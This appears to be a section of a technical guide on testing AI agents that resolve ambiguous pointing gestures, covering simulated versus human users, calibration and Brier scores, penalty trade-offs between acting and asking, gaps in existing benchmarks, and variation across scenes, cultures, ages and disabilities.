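In each scene, the agent should be able to act, preview its target or ask a question, and its instructions should state the penalty for each outcome. People give the most realistic answers to the agent's questions, but hiring them for every run is expensive, so many tests use a language model as a simulated user.

Simulated users can make a test too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated user in a customer-service test and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated user. Most general-purpose models made the test easier, partly because they gave more information at once and tolerated the agent's mistakes. For example, 29% of people's messages were short,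 compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated user who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. A gesture test would have the same problem if the simulated user said "the white cup on the left" as soon as the agent hesitated.

The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user instead of Sonnet 3.7. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tried three sets of checks for simulators, and none detected when a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback. A gesture test should therefore score the agent against the recorded target, not by the simulated user's stated satisfaction.

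Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For gestures, people should also test previews, because a simulated user that inspects every preview will catch wrong targets that someone looking elsewhere would miss.

Testers can also use pairs of scenes to estimate how well an agent would do after asking a question, without needing a user to answer it. The estimate is similar to the one Huang and colleagues made in AM-BENCH. It assumes that an agent that asks in the ambiguous scene will then do as well as it did in the clear one. This overrates vague questions because it treats every question as if it got a perfect answer. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of written conversations, deducts 4 of 10 points when a model's questions don't address the most important missing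 detail. A gesture test could make a similar deduction when a robot asks which colour cup the user means and both cups are white.

The test should also include some unhelpful answers from the user. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) describes a test of 480 instructions about objects in pictures, just under half of them ambiguous. Some of its dialogues settle what the user means and others don't. If the user answers "that one" without pointing again, the agent should notice that it still doesn't know which cup to take.

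### What to measure

Target accuracy is the share of scenes in which the agent chooses the right target. The tester should measure it once for the agent's best guess before it asks any questions and again for its final choice, because good answers to its questions can lead the agent to the right target even when it reads gestures poorly.

To measure calibration error, the tester groups the scenes by the agent's confidence before asking and compares that confidence with how often the agent was right:

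calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of scenes in group b, and N is the total. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in 60 scenes and right in 48 of them, or 80%. In the other 40, it is 60% confident and right in 24, or 60%. The agent's calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

An agent can have a low calibration error without being any use. If two cups are equally often the target, an agent that ignores the gesture and always gives each one 50% is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score exposes this. For each scene, it is

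Brier score = Σ (p_i − t_i)²

where p_i is the agent's probability for candidate i, and t_i is 1 for the true target and 0 for the others. The tester averages this over all scenes, and lower is better. The agent that always says 50% scores 0.5. One that gives its best guess 90% and is right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.18.

The tester should also sort the scenes by the agent's confidence, from highest to lowest, and find how often its best guess is wrong in the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. This shows how the error rate changes as the agent acts on more scenes instead of asking. An agent that deletes files needs a very low error rate on the scenes it is surest about, even if it has to ask about most of the others.

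An agent misses a question when it doesn't ask but the panel would have, even if it guesses right, and it asks a needless question when the panel would have acted. If the agent misses many questions, it helps to check which candidates it considered. In *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding*, Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino (2026) tested whether models could find every object that fitted the conversation so far. The models often settled on too few objects too early. A robot that lists only one of the two cups hasn't noticed the ambiguity, but if it lists both as equally likely and still acts, its ask threshold is too low.

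Finally, the total penalty adds up the points for right acts, wrong acts, questions and previews. The points for a preview should include the delay and any correction the user has to make.

### Two agents and 100 scenes

Suppose a tester runs two agents on 50 pairs of scenes (100 in total) and scores them with the point values used for the FETCH-POMDP robot. A correct action earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 12.5, and a question loses 6. Agent A always acts without asking and is right in 80 scenes, so it scores 800 − 250 = 550. Agent B acts without asking in 70 scenes and is right in 66. It asks one question in each of the other 30, then acts correctly in 29 of them. With 95 correct actions, 5 wrong ones and 30 questions, it scores 950 − 62.5 − 180 = 707.5.

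The table adds Agent C, which asks every time and is right in 97 scenes. It also shows how the totals change with the penalty for a wrong action.

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Questions | No penalty | −12.5 | −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 800 | 550 | −1,200 |
| B | 95 | 5 | 30 | 770 | 707.5 | 270 |
| C | 97 | 3 | 100 | 370 | 332.5 | 70 |

With no penalty for errors, A beats B 800 to 770. B makes 15 fewer errors than A but asks 30 questions, so it beats A whenever a wrong act scores below −2. With the penalty at −12.5, B stays ahead as long as each question deducts less than 11.25 points. C is the most accurate, but it never wins in this table because so many of its questions change nothing. The tester should set the penalties for errors and questions before running the test and publish the break-even points, so that designers who would set different penalties can still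 choose an agent.

A may read gestures as well as B despite its lower score. Suppose both agents make the same best guesses. A is then right in 66 of the 70 scenes where B acted without asking, but in only 14 of the 30 where B asked. Its error rate is 20% over all 100 scenes but only about 6% over the 70 where B didn't ask. If A was also less confident in the other 30, the designer could get B's result by having A ask whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold.

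A and C both score zero on AgentAbstain's paired score. If all of B's questions came in ambiguous scenes and it was right in every clear one, it handled 30 of the 50 pairs correctly, or 60%. B failed to ask in the other 20 ambiguous scenes but guessed right in 16 of them. Counting all 20 as failures makes sense for an agent that deletes files but is too harsh for one that fetches cups.

Fifty pairs are also too few for a precise comparison. If the two agents guess alike, a new set of 50 similar pairs could easily give B a lead anywhere from about 30 to 290 points.

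### What existing benchmarks leave out

Most pointing benchmarks don't let the model ask for clarification. EgoPoint-Bench has one right answer for each question, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its short questions and answers are unlike real multi-turn conversations. EgoPoint-Ground, by Li and colleagues, scores the box the model draws around the target. Many of its images contain several objects of the same category, so it could test whether a model asks when it should, but the model has to choose an object even when the target is unclear. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about first-person videos and gives each gesture a single target. A model that guesses does better on all of these tests than one that says it doesn't know.

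Screen benchmarks similarly don't test whether an agent asks which of two buttons the user means. ScreenSpot-Pro requires a click for every instruction. VenusBench-GD includes impossible instructions, but these test whether the agent recognises that a button doesn't exist.

*Plug-and-Play Clarifier* (2025) introduces a set of 500 first-person examples that combine pointing with ambiguous questions, built specifically to test clarification. Another 500 images have faults such as blur or poor framing, and the right response is to tell the user how to fix the picture. A gesture test should include some images like these, because asking "which cup?" won't help if the camera has cut off the user's hand.

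EgoUseBench lets agents ask clarifying questions, but it scores only the final state of the website. In one task, the user asks for the candy right next to a blue bag, and there is a different candy on each side. Terra asked which side the user meant, then added the correct one to the cart. Three other models added the same candy without asking and got the same score. Chen and colleagues reviewed 78 successful runs by these four models on the ambiguous tasks. In 69 of them, the model chose while at least two readings of the request were still possible.

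Each of the six main models asked a clarifying question in at most one of the 28 ambiguous tasks when the video arrived as they worked, and in at most two when they had the whole recording beforehand. Some asked more often in longer tasks that mixed ambiguity with changing requests or scenes. In those tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash got a clarifying answer in 26 of the 68 where one was available, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in nine. A tester who used only one kind of task would misjudge how often Gemini asks.

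### Changing the scene

An agent that does well at a tidy table may fail across a crowded room. The tester should vary at least these conditions:

| Condition | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 metre | 4 metres |
| Clutter | Two objects | Twenty, some identical |
| Words and gesture | Both fit the target | The noun fits a neighbouring object |
| Camera angle | Close to the user's eye | Across the room, from the side |
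| Visibility | Target in plain view | Target behind something |

Testing every combination would take 32 versions of each scene. Starting with every condition at its easier setting and changing one at a time is more practical, since it takes six sets of pairs. The tester can then add the combinations most likely to cause trouble, such as distance with clutter.

People may gesture differently depending on whether they can see the target. For *Pointing to Visible and Invisible Targets*, Flack, Naylor and Leavens (2018) asked 605 passers-by for directions to local landmarks. When the landmark was in plain view, most people pointed once, with the index finger. When it was out of view, they often pointed with the index finger and then made a second gesture with the whole hand. An agent that looks only for an extended index finger would miss the second gesture.

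### Including different users

The way people point varies between cultures, although the basic gesture seems to be widespread. *Communicative Functions in Children Raised in Three Different Social Contexts in Colombia* describes a comparison in which babies from seven cultures started pointing at about the same age.

The language an adult is speaking can change how they point. *Language as a cultural trigger* reports that when Bengali-English bilinguals spoke English, they used something other than the hand, such as the head, lips or eyes, for about 22% of their pointing. When they spoke Bengali, this rose to about 46%, mainly because they pointed by hand half as often. An agent that tracks only hands could therefore miss nearly half of a user's pointing in Bengali and less than a quarter in English.

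The evidence on age is mixed. *Effects of Aging and Tai Chi on a Finger-Pointing Task* found that older adults were slower and less accurate than students and made more wrong movements, although those who practised tai chi did about as well as the students on some measures. But *Old adults preserve motor flexibility during rapid reaching* found that older adults' movements ended in a smaller area than young adults'. For the larger target, this area was about 4.4 mm wide for older adults and 6.4 mm for young adults. Both studies used targets within reach, where a few millimetres matter. Across a room, how someone holds their arm may matter more, so the tester needs to measure older users' accuracy at that distance instead of assuming it is lower.

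The same is true of disability. *The Effects of Ageing and Visual Field Loss on Pointing* included eight people with glaucoma, who had to touch the place on a screen where a spot had appeared for a tenth of a second, a very different task from pointing out a jar on a shelf to a robot. A gesture test should include people with tremor, limited arm movement or sight loss, giving ordinary instructions in the way they find easiest. The eight people who recorded EgoPoint-Bench's real scenes and the 17 in EgoPoint-Ground are too few to represent this range of users.

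Simulated users may also represent some groups of people less accurately than others. Seshadri and colleagues compared an agent's success with simulated users to its success with people in the United States. The two differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Testers should report results for each group of users separately, because an average can hide a serious problem. If an agent finds the right target 95% of the time for 90 users and 50% of the time for another 10, its average is still 90.5%. Testers should also check calibration for each group. If an agent's confidence is suitably low when it has trouble reading someone's gestures, it can ask that person more often or suggest another way to point, such as tapping the target on a screen.
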